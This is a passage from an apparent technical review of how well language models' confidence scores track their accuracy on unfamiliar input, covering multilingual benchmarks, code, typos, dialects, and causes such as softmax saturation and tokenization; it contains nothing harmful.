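LLaMA3 has by far the best-calibrated English, but also the largest gap in ECE between English and the other languages, at 18.5 points. Qwen3's gap is only 1.6 points, compared with 5.4 for Qwen2.5. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages, against 29 for Qwen2.5. Olmo3 is slightly better calibrated outside English, but only because its English calibration is the worst of the eight models. For Phi, Qwen3 and Olmo3, the 95% confidence intervals for ECE in English and in the other languages overlap.

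The drop in AUROC is more consistent, ranging from 6 to 16 points, and the intervals overlap only for Olmo3. This disagrees with Xue and colleagues, who found about the same discrimination in all five of their languages. Four of those languages have plenty of training text, while MMMLU also includes Swahili and Yoruba, so the choice of languages may explain part of the difference.

Some of the benchmark's individual results can't be right as printed. ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score, because the average size of an error is at most its root mean square. For Mistral in Bengali, Zhou and colleagues give an ECE of 49.7 points, but the Brier score of 0.117 limits ECE to about 34 points. Ten results for Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek fail this check, so the averages for these three models are less reliable. All ten have an accuracy below 14%, while random guessing would reach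 25%, probably because the models often produced something other than one of the four letters.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether calibration improves with the amount of training text in a language. LLaMA3's training data has not been released, so they used each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, as a proxy. Across the languages of Belebele, this share had a rank correlation of −0.59 with LLaMA3's Brier score (lower is better) and +0.66 with its AUROC (higher is better), so confidence tended to be more useful in languages with more web text. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so the AUROC is better evidence that the confidence signal itself differs between languages.

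Model size alone does not seem to improve calibration. A LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters had an average ECE of 23.5 points on MMMLU, about the same as the version with 8 billion. Zhou and colleagues found better-calibrated confidence a few layers before the end of the network.

### How much the gap depends on the measurement

The fivefold gap for LLaMA3 is specific to one test and one way of measuring confidence. On Belebele, the same model has an ECE of 4.0 points in English and 10.9 on average over all language varieties. Zhou and colleagues also tried two other ways of measuring confidence on a smaller sample of MMMLU. When they used the probability of the answer letter the model wrote, the ECE was 6.7 points in English and 12.2 in the other languages. When they compared the probabilities of the full option texts, it was 20.1 and 27.0. English was better calibrated each time, but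 by 5 to 7 points rather than 18.5.

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller errors for a closely related model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on GlobalMMLU, which has the same kind of exam in 42 languages. The average ECE was 2.3 points for the base model and about 7 after they trained it to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues had used Meta's own instruction-tuned version, and the two groups computed confidence differently. Llama-3.1 therefore doesn't always have an ECE as high as 23 points outside English.

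### Too confident or not confident enough?

On MMMLU, LLaMA3 is underconfident outside English, although language models are often said to be overconfident in rare languages. Its average confidence in English is 59% and its accuracy is 61%. In the other languages, its average confidence falls to 34%, while its accuracy is 41%. The difference is largest in Japanese, with 24% confidence and 43% accuracy. A system that accepted only answers above 50% confidence would reject most of LLaMA3's correct answers outside English.

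Aya, a model built for multilingual use, is overconfident in all languages, including English. Its average confidence on MMMLU is 77%, but it answers only about half of the questions correctly. On Belebele, its confidence is 82% and its accuracy is 68%. The distribution of its confidence scores has much the same shape in English as in other languages.

A model can also be poorly calibrated when its average confidence is close to its accuracy. In Swahili, LLaMA3's average confidence (31.5%) almost equals its accuracy (32.2%), but its ECE is 24 points, so it must be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

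LLaMA3's pattern also reverses when the model has to write out an answer. Zhou and colleagues gave it open factual questions in seven languages and school mathematics problems in eight. Averaged over four confidence signals, ECE on the factual questions was 18 points in English and 35 in the other languages. On the mathematics problems, it was 15 and 30. In Bengali, the model got 14% of the mathematics problems right, and confidence from token probabilities had an ECE of 73 points, which is possible only if confidence was far above accuracy.

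The model's judgment of whether its mathematics answer was true did not follow this pattern, with an ECE of 11 points in English and 13 in other languages. The question "Is the proposed answer correct?" was always in English, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model's response depended mostly on that wording, regardless of the problem's language.

Further training can raise a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, as happened on Yoruba questions when Huang and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with data that contained no Yoruba. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident thus depends on the model, its training and the form of the answer, as well as on the language. A correction that lowers confidence in every low-resource language would help Aya but make LLaMA3's multiple-choice scores worse.

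### When guessing looks well calibrated

LLaMA3's ECE on MMMLU is 8.2 points in Yoruba, lower than in any other tested language except English. Its accuracy there is 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its average confidence is 29.4%. A model that can't distinguish the options gives each a probability of roughly 25% and is right about a quarter of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

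On Belebele, LLaMA3 answers 32.5% of the questions correctly in Lao and 87.8% in English. Its ECE is lower in Lao, at 2.1 points compared with 4.0 in English, but its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 in Lao and 0.88 in English.

The Brier score can mislead in the same way. A model that gives 25% confidence to every answer and is right 25% of the time has a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. With 50% confidence and 50% accuracy, the score is 0.25, which is worse. Accordingly, LLaMA3 has a better Brier score on MMMLU in Yoruba (0.19) than in Spanish (0.22), although it gets 52% of the Spanish questions right and its confidence separates right from wrong answers much better in Spanish.

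Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance. Their example is LLaMA3, which is 23.1% accurate in Chinese. Of all 15 languages, Chinese has the worst ECE, at 42 points, but nearly the best Brier score outside English.

Confidence scores can remain uninformative even after researchers correct them. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, whose accuracy on Arabic medical questions was only about seven percentage points above chance. Its raw confidence averaged about 61%, which was far too high. After a one-parameter correction, the calibration error was small, and confidence was roughly 27% to 35% on 98% of the Arabic questions. But the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly (AUROC was at most 0.60 in either language),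 so they would give a doctor very little help in deciding which answers to check.

### Stated confidence in newer models

The models in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark are small by 2026 standards. Tests of stronger commercial models cover far fewer languages. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and Marathi, a language of western India. Each model gave its confidence as a percentage before trying a question and again after answering it.

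Kale used Google Translate to put 750 English trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles into Marathi, and native speakers checked samples. Three native speakers also used Marathi news reports to write 201 new questions, such as which city a local politician had visited in 2023. The table compares the ECE, in points, on the factual questions.

| Model and time of the estimate | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
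|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 19.5 | 20.5 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 19.4 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 7.1 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 7.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

Translation made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 and a moderate one for Claude. On mathematics and logic, ECE changed by at most 4 points in either model. The local questions were much harder to judge. Even after the models had answered, AUROC on these questions was only 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude, against 0.61 and 0.70 on English trivia. Testing on only 201 questions inflates ECE, but probably by a few points at most, less than the increases here.

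This suggests that, for these models, whether the training text covers the subject matters more than whether the question is in English. But Kale warns that the two Marathi tests differ in more than local knowledge. For instance, the local questions concern fairly recent news, and graders could give partial credit on them.

### Decision models in many languages

Decision models, a newer kind of language model, have been tested in more languages. They return a probability for each option an application offers instead of writing text. Companies use them to route customer requests or block harmful messages, so software often acts on the probabilities directly. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model, Jev, and two open models on 37 datasets, including Belebele and a topic-classification test in 205 language varieties.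 Jev's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated overall, but all three models did worse in low-resource languages.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested whether confidence falls along with accuracy by running 25 open decision models on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. In English, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.4 points on average. In the other languages, accuracy was an average of 3.5 points lower than in English, and confidence was 1.8 points lower. Accuracy and confidence fell by 7.3 and 3.9 points in Swahili, 7.8 and 5.0 in Tamil, and 1.7 and 0.9 in German. Overconfidence was greater than in English for 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

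So confidence did fall in the harder languages, but only about half as much as it should have. It also ranked answers less well, with AUROC falling from 0.89 in English to 0.87 on average, and to 0.85 in Tamil. These losses are much smaller than most of those in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. Du and colleagues' models are larger and newer, their developers trained them specifically to return probabilities, and the 13 languages include none as rare as Lao or Yoruba.

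Results varied widely by task. Accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on reasoning questions, but on knowledge questions accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3. The worst case was detecting harmful content in Swahili, where overconfidence grew by 11.6 points.

Results in Tamil also depended on the underlying model. All eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Overconfidence grew by 5.3 points for the models built on Qwen3.8 and by 1.5 for those built on Gemma 4. The groups differed little in German, Spanish and Malay.

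Du and colleagues also had the models answer the same questions in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. The models were more accurate on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language. On Belebele, accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the language model's translations and 94.1% on the human ones. The models were also less overconfident on the language model's translations. Tests that researchers translate with a language model can therefore make a model look more reliable than it is on text that people wrote. Kale's translated questions might have the same weakness, although Google Translate may not produce the same effect.

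Some models keep their calibration across languages. *Zuse* (2026) describes three decision models for European languages and compares their confidence with their accuracy on matching questions in 26 of those languages. For the largest model, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across languages, close to the 1.4 or so expected from chance alone. The calibration error differed far more between tasks, from 0.7 points on the best to 9.1 on a Norwegian quiz, where the model was overconfident. Like the results on Kale's Marathi questions, the quiz results suggest that local knowledge can be a bigger problem than the language itself.

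Good calibration in one language is also a poor basis for choosing a model for another. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared 11 decision models in up to 122 languages. It scored each model by its improvement on the Brier score of a uniform guess, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On Belebele, Microsoft's Decision-1 had the best score in English, but another model significantly beat it in 37 of 105 other languages. In Burmese, Decision-1 scored 0.34 and Jev 0.81. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, ranked eighth of ten on a set of mostly translated tasks in twelve languages, but first on exam questions written in each language for its speakers.

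## What happens with unseen constructions, code and subject matter?

Unfamiliar input also includes new sentence structures and subjects in a language the model handles well, and programming languages with almost no published code.

### Known words in new structures

COGS is an artificial test of new combinations, in which a model translates simple English sentences into logical formulas. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses it to separate lexical from structural generalization. In lexical generalization, only the position of a word is new. The training data uses "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". In structural generalization, the sentence structure is new. Phrases such as "on the plate" describe only grammatical objects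 in the training data, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test includes sentences where they describe the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned".

BART, an older language model, got every sentence right when the test resembled the training data and 77.5% right when the test required generalization. Its accuracy was close to zero on sentences with new structures. Parsers with built-in rules for combining the meanings of phrases got nearly all of these right, so the sentences have clear answers and BART's difficulty with them is epistemic. Weißenhorn and colleagues did not measure confidence, but a confidence score that matched the 77.5% average accuracy would be far too high for new structures. Pooling results across languages can similarly hide poor calibration in one of them.

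*Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) measured confidence on a more practical version of the task, translating English requests into programs. Two of its datasets, SMCalFlow and TreeDST, contain requests to a digital assistant. The other two, Spider and CoSQL, contain questions that a model must turn into SQL, a database query language. The paper used the probability of a program's least likely token as the confidence in the whole program, since one wrong token can ruin it. On SMCalFlow, BART-large had an ECE of 6 points with this measure and 17 with the average token probability.

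Each test request's perplexity under a small language model trained on the training requests served as an estimate of how unfamiliar the request was. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. On SMCalFlow, accuracy fell as perplexity rose, and confidence fell at about the same rate. On Spider, accuracy was only weakly related to perplexity, while confidence rose with perplexity.

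Training set size explains little of the difference in calibration between SMCalFlow (108,753 examples) and Spider (7,794). When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained a small model on only 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, its token-level ECE rose from 1.3 to 2.4 points, still well below the 7.6 on Spider. Query difficulty mattered more. For the best-calibrated model, ECE was about twice as high on "extra-hard" queries as on easy ones, because its confidence did not fall enough as accuracy dropped.

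Some of the overconfidence on Spider comes from strict marking. A query was marked wrong unless it matched the reference exactly, even if the only difference was single quotes instead of double quotes. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme ran the queries and compared the results instead, the model they examined was still overconfident, but less so. The finding that confidence rises with perplexity is based on a few group averages from a test of about 1,000 questions, so it is weaker evidence than the SMCalFlow result.

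### New subjects and styles

A confidence score for a whole output doesn't show which part of it is likely to be wrong. Lin, Liu and Shang (2023), in *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification*, computed a separate probability for each part. Their T5-based model converts a sentence into a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are the relations between them. They trained it on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on seven other collections, including customer emails, conversations about scheduling meetings, and texts about tourism in Norway.

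On the two largest of these collections, the nodes and edges with the lowest confidence were right less than half the time. A parser based on a hand-written grammar got more than 90% of them right. Low confidence was therefore still a sign of likely errors on unfamiliar text, and was precise enough to show where a second system could help.

Lin and colleagues used this to combine the two parsers, giving the grammar more weight wherever T5 was uncertain. They scored each output by its overlap with the correct graph, where 100 is a perfect match. T5 scored 96.6 on the newspaper text but averaged 91.5 on the other seven collections, where the grammar averaged 92.6 and the combination 94.6. These results are evidence of good discrimination but not of good calibration, and Lin and colleagues warn that models like theirs tend to give likely outputs too little probability.

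### Confidence in program code

Code is convenient for studying confidence because tests can check the answers automatically. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested models on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. Expected calibration error ranged from 9 to 73 points. Of the completed lines with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. Averaging the token probabilities may explain part of the gap, since it also produced overconfidence in Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's experiments.

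Spiess and colleagues found that Codex, an early code model, was well calibrated when predicting single tokens of code that programmers had written, which is what it was trained to do. But a token probability does not necessarily indicate how likely a finished line is to pass a test, even when the code looks familiar.

More recent methods rank programs better but remain far from reliable. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tests five code models and reports an average AUROC of 0.696 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text. Combining three signals designed for code raises it to 0.776. These signals are the entropy of the token probabilities, agreement among the model's outlines of the algorithm, and agreement in how its programs behave when run. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) finds only a weak link between correctness and signals from a single run of the model, and calls the stated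 confidence of small models unreliable.

*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested seven models on a simpler task, classifying existing code. The models had to detect security vulnerabilities in C functions and predict whether programs would fail. Across 13 uncertainty signals, ECE ranged from 2 to 49 points on vulnerability detection and reached 72 on failure prediction. The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so code models can be badly calibrated even without distribution shift.

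Standard corrections often reduced ECE to a few points, but they barely helped the models decide which predictions to pass to a person. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured this by averaging the accuracy of the remaining predictions as a model deferred more of its least certain ones. For one signal from the model CodeBERT, a correction cut ECE from 13 points to 2, but this average stayed at about 0.75 because the correction changed the scale of the scores and left their order almost intact. Correction reduced the ECE of the signal that had started at 72 points to 0.1, but that signal still ranked predictions much worse than the best signals did.

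### Languages with almost no public code

Gleam and MoonBit are general-purpose programming languages whose first stable or public versions appeared in 2024. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated three sets of programming tasks into both languages and compared the results with those in seven languages that are more common. The table shows results for two of their four models, as the percentage of hard tasks each solved in one attempt, averaged over ten runs.

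| Language | Public GitHub repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78 | 89 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65 | 69 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54 | 84 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32 | 52 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

On easier tasks, the models solved up to 20% in Gleam and 18% in MoonBit, partly because some solutions, such as `l * l * l` for the volume of a cube, look the same in many languages. Further training on the small amount of available code, along with a method for restoring the models' ability to follow instructions, raised the success rate on hard tasks above 25%, so much of the original uncertainty was epistemic. The training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini end in October 2023, before the stable release of either language, so newer models may do better without the extra training.

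For Gleam and MoonBit, only the models' accuracy is known, not their calibration. On the hard tasks, any confidence above a few percent would have been too high. A syntax checker could catch many of the errors without a confidence score. It would reject about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam, because that code broke the grammar of the language.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) measures confidence in rare programming languages, although mostly with multiple-choice questions about them. Six models answered questions about 37 languages, and the study measured overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy. The models were more overconfident in COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python and JavaScript, where they were well calibrated or underconfident. Overconfidence rose with a language's rarity, with correlations of 0.68 to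 0.80 across three popularity rankings.

The finding that confidence falls too little in rare languages is plausible, but this study doesn't firmly establish it. In another of its analyses, overestimation grows with accuracy, which contradicts the main result. The study also reports the same correlation and p-value (about 2 in 100 million) for the 37 languages and for the six models, but a rank correlation among only six models can't be that significant.

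Raw token probabilities are also hard to compare between programming languages. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measures perplexity on 2,254 files from 881 projects and finds it lower in strongly typed languages, which enforce strict rules about kinds of data, than in scripting languages. A model may thus be more confident in one language simply because its syntax is more predictable.

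### Different instructions for the same question

Xia and colleagues tested whether rewording the instruction changes a model's confidence in its answer to the same question. They used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", with 11 models and ten ways of measuring confidence. On a set of English science questions, confidence in equivalent answers varied little between versions, with an average standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.11 depending on the method.

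Most methods' confidence scores also changed little when the answer itself changed, which makes this stability less reassuring. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On the science questions, the result was 0.03 for stated percentages and at most 0.21 for any method. One probe scored zero because its only input is the question. A high value isn't necessarily good, since random scores unrelated to the answer reached 0.18 in a simulation.

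### Misspelled text

Typos sometimes lower a model's confidence along with its accuracy. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) adds typos at a rate of 20% to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy of a small decision model fell by 10 points, but its ECE rose by only 3, with a confidence interval from −2 to 9. If the model was overconfident throughout, its confidence must have fallen by about 7 points. On sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, accuracy fell by 13 points and ECE rose by 7. Larger models changed fewer of their decisions.

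A model's probabilities can also get worse while its accuracy falls only slightly. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), the heaviest keyboard typos in French text lowered the accuracy of six models by between 0.9 and 4 points. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, lost less accuracy with heavy typos than with light ones, but by a standard measure it gave the correct answers less probability.

A confidence threshold for accepting answers can fail after small changes to the text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets thresholds on clean text to meet a 95% reliability target. Every system tested met the target on new clean text but missed it when 10% of the words contained errors. Very high confidence also gave no protection against typos chosen to change a decision. In one model, decisions made with 0.9999 confidence were not clearly harder to overturn than those made with 0.99.

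Typos can also make a model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tests a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. On school mathematics problems, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.67 with clean text, 0.63 with real human misspellings, and 0.58 with artificially swapped characters. The swaps could damage the numbers in a problem, and accuracy was only 37% with them, compared with 77% with real misspellings. Tests with artificial noise may therefore exaggerate the effect of ordinary typos on confidence.

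### Dialects and mixed languages

Evidence on dialect is sparse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) rewrites exam questions in African American English and reports average drops in accuracy of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. It compares accuracy and the style of explanations, so it doesn't show whether confidence also fell.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measures calibration on 266 examples of Indian English. Its hypothesis was that the decision model Jev would be worse calibrated on these than on other short texts. Instead, Jev's calibration error was 6 points, the lowest of the 22 models tested, against its median of 16 on seven other tasks. But the other tasks used different questions and texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. Testing the same examples in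 standard English would do that.

Many people in India mix Hindi and English in one sentence, a style known as Hinglish. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested whether probes on hidden states could still detect wrong answers in Hinglish. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. Llama-3.1's accuracy was 86% in English but only 24% in both Hindi and Hinglish, and Mistral's fell from 61% to under 1%. Probes trained only on English or only on Hindi still had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99 on Hinglish.

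Accuracy falls sharply here while the probes still seem to separate right answers from wrong ones, but their task may have been easier than it looks. Singh marked answers by the words they shared with a single reference answer. A correct answer in English to a Hindi question would usually count as wrong, so a probe could score well partly by detecting the language of the answer. The probes also had very few right answers to learn from, only 17 out of 2,242 for Mistral in Hindi. Singh trained the probes as if right and wrong answers were equally common, so their raw scores would be poor estimates of the chance that an answer is right.

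Singh created the Hinglish text by replacing some Hindi words with English ones from a dictionary. Real messages are less regular, and the test doesn't cover the several ways people often spell Hindi words in Latin letters. A classifier in *Cyberbullying Detection in Hinglish Text Using MURIL and Explainable AI* (2025) gave 950 Hinglish messages a confidence of 1.0, far more than it gave any lower score, and some of its high-confidence decisions were wrong.

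## Why does confidence go wrong on unfamiliar input?

Some models in these tests were too confident on unfamiliar input and others not confident enough, so a single cause is unlikely. Researchers have proposed several causes. Softmax can turn large scores into near-certainty, tokenizers split text in some languages into many pieces, and tuning after the main training can raise confidence. The amount of training data also seems to affect how well uncertainty tracks errors.

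### Softmax and large scores

Softmax converts a model's scores, called logits, into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. With two possible answers and logits of 2 and 0, the top answer gets a probability of e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. Multiplying both logits by five gives 10 and 0, which raises the probability to 0.99995 without any new evidence about the answer. Softmax is then saturated, meaning that a larger difference would hardly change the probabilities.

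Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this happens to a common type of classifier when its input is extreme enough. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays inside one region, where the logits are

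f(αx) = αVx + a

with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. The differences between the logits then grow in proportion to α, and the probability of one class approaches 1. The proof covers almost every starting input, as long as no two rows of V are identical. Dividing all logits by a fixed number, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't prevent this, because the differences still grow without limit.

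Hein and colleagues also show that another type of classifier, the radial basis function network, does better. Its scores depend on the distance to the training examples, and it gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to other measures of uncertainty. It proves that, under mild conditions, a ReLU classifier's uncertainty settles at a fixed level as one feature of the input grows without limit, so it doesn't keep rising as the input moves further from the training data. The same holds for ensembles under several uncertainty measures, so using several networks doesn't solve the problem.

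### Does this apply to language models?

The proofs don't carry over directly to language models, because they need inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that even images fall outside their theorem, since pixel values have a maximum. Text is even more constrained, because each token in the vocabulary is represented by a fixed list of numbers. The numbers for a Shan sentence are therefore not those for an English sentence multiplied by a large factor.

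Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, normalize their hidden states. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the numbers in a hidden state and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying every number by five barely changes the output. Most models do this just before they compute the logits. The model's weights and the number of entries in its hidden state therefore determine the largest possible difference between two logits.

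*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a similar result for whole networks. The proof applies to the output of infinitely wide networks trained until they stop improving, averaged over random starting weights. One layer normalization anywhere in such a network keeps this average output within a limit for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow indefinitely. Small real networks trained on simple curves behaved as predicted. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because some weights fit the training data equally well but still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

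Confidence can still be high when the logits are bounded. With two options, a logit difference of 10 already gives a confidence of 0.99995, and a language model can easily produce that difference. So with normalization, the proof that confidence must approach certainty on extreme input no longer applies, but normalization doesn't ensure that confidence falls on unfamiliar text.

Language models also use normalization to lower their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons add to the hidden state in directions that barely affect the logits. This makes the hidden state longer, so normalization shrinks the part that does affect the logits.

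In a simplified example, suppose the useful part of the hidden state has length 3 and gives logits of 2 and 0. If entropy neurons add a part of length 4 at a right angle to it, the total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalization then shrinks the useful part to three-fifths of its former size. The logits become 1.2 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.88 to 0.77, but the preferred answer stays the same.

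Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens, which models fall back on when very uncertain. Models learn both mechanisms from their training text, so the neurons may not respond by the right amount in a language that was rare in that text.

Some experiments do find that confidence falls on unfamiliar input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets and measured how different each test set was from the training data. As the difference grew, the predictions moved closer to the best single prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data.

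Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images produced smaller values in the later layers of image networks, so constants built into the network largely determined the output. In Hein and colleagues' proof, these values grow instead, which may be why the two results are opposite. Only one of the eight datasets Kang and colleagues tested contained text, and it consisted of Amazon reviews classified by a small transformer called DistilBERT. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool a network.

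This drift towards the average can produce high or low confidence, depending on the training data. If 90% of the training reviews are positive, the average prediction is 90% positive, but on multiple-choice questions with four equally common answers, it is 25% for each. This drift could explain why LLaMA3 was underconfident on non-English exam questions, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Words split into many tokens

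Suppose a tokenizer splits a word into three tokens in one language and its translation into nine in another, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The word then has a probability of 0.73 and its translation 0.39. Length normalization, here the geometric mean of the token probabilities, gives 0.9 for both.

Some languages need many more tokens than others. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) counts tokens in 111 languages with the tokenizer of a Qwen3 model. Odia, spoken in eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English. Hindi needs more than four times as many, even though it has plenty of training text. Odia and Burmese, which the model officially supports, need many more tokens than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't support. If splitting text into more tokens distorts confidence, this should also affect some languages with plenty of training text.

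Splitting a word into several tokens does not necessarily lower its probability. If the first token leaves only one plausible continuation, the remaining tokens can have probabilities close to 1. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that a perfect model would give a text the same probability however the tokenizer split it.

Lesci and colleagues measured how much splitting a piece of text into tokens changes the probability that real models give it. Common tokenizer algorithms add tokens to the vocabulary one at a time and stop at a chosen size, such as 32,000. The last tokens added and the first ones left out are therefore similar, except that the text of those left out has to be split in two. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, having its own token made a piece of text up to 17 times as probable. At 850 million parameters the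 factor was about 2.7, and it may be smaller in today's much larger models. Where the effect remains, multiplying token probabilities will make answers in heavily split languages look less likely than they should.

Ignoring alternative tokenizations is another possible source of error, but a minor one. A model can produce the same text through different sequences of tokens, but the usual calculation of the text's probability counts only the standard sequence. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) estimates how much counting the others changes two models' bits per character, a measure of how well they predict text. The difference is usually below 0.5%, but reaches 1% for Urdu, 1.3% for Basque and 2% for transcribed speech. This is far too small to explain the calibration gaps between languages.

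Length normalization can reverse a length bias instead of removing it. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on translation, summarization and school mathematics. Longer outputs looked more uncertain when uncertainty was measured by the probability of the whole sequence, but less uncertain under two measures that correct for length. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so neither trend was justified for translation.

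A small change to the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is unsure how a word begins and gives its first token a probability of 0.4, but gives each later token 0.99. The table compares the two ways of scoring the word.

| Tokens in the word | Product of probabilities | Length-normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The model's uncertainty is about the same in both cases, but the word with more tokens gets a much higher normalized score because its easy tokens offset the difficult one.

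Vashurin and colleagues correct for this by fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty from output length and subtracting the prediction. For summaries and mathematics, where quality varies with length, they keep the part of the trend that reflects quality. The correction improved how well the scores ranked outputs by quality. But all the translations were into English, so the tests don't show whether a line fitted in one language works in another. A line fitted to English answers could be badly wrong for Odia, where a short answer may have as many tokens as a long English one.

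Answer length can also distort evaluations of uncertainty scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) finds that some automatic measures of correctness depend on the length of the answer. An uncertainty score with the same length bias then looks better than it is, and a token count can score about as well.

*TokEval* (2026) compares models trained with different tokenizers. A tokenizer specialized for the training languages breaks text in other languages into fragments of about one byte. The models' predictions for these fragments are very uncertain but calibrated, so heavy splitting doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident about the next token. The confidence score for a whole answer may still be misleading. Codex's token probabilities, for example, were well calibrated on existing code but were a poor guide to whether a finished line would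 work.

Models also seem more sensitive to exactly how text is split in languages that need many tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, gave models the same text divided into tokens in nonstandard ways. Performance fell by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, and the models were more sensitive in languages that normally need more tokens. Typos and unusual spellings also change how text is split, so they may reduce performance more in these languages. The results don't show whether confidence fell as well.

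### Tuning on instructions

After the main training, developers usually tune a model on examples of requests and good answers. Huang and colleagues tested how this tuning affects calibration in languages that are probably missing from the tuning data. They tuned Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three instruction datasets, then tested the models on multiple-choice exams in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX, with up to ten options) and 42 languages (GlobalMMLU, with four). To measure confidence, they scored each option by how predictable its text was to the model and converted the scores into probabilities.

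On GlobalMMLU, tuning raised the average ECE for all nine combinations of model and dataset, with the largest increase for Gemma2-2B tuned on OpenHermes. The table shows this case with and without label smoothing, which changes the training targets.

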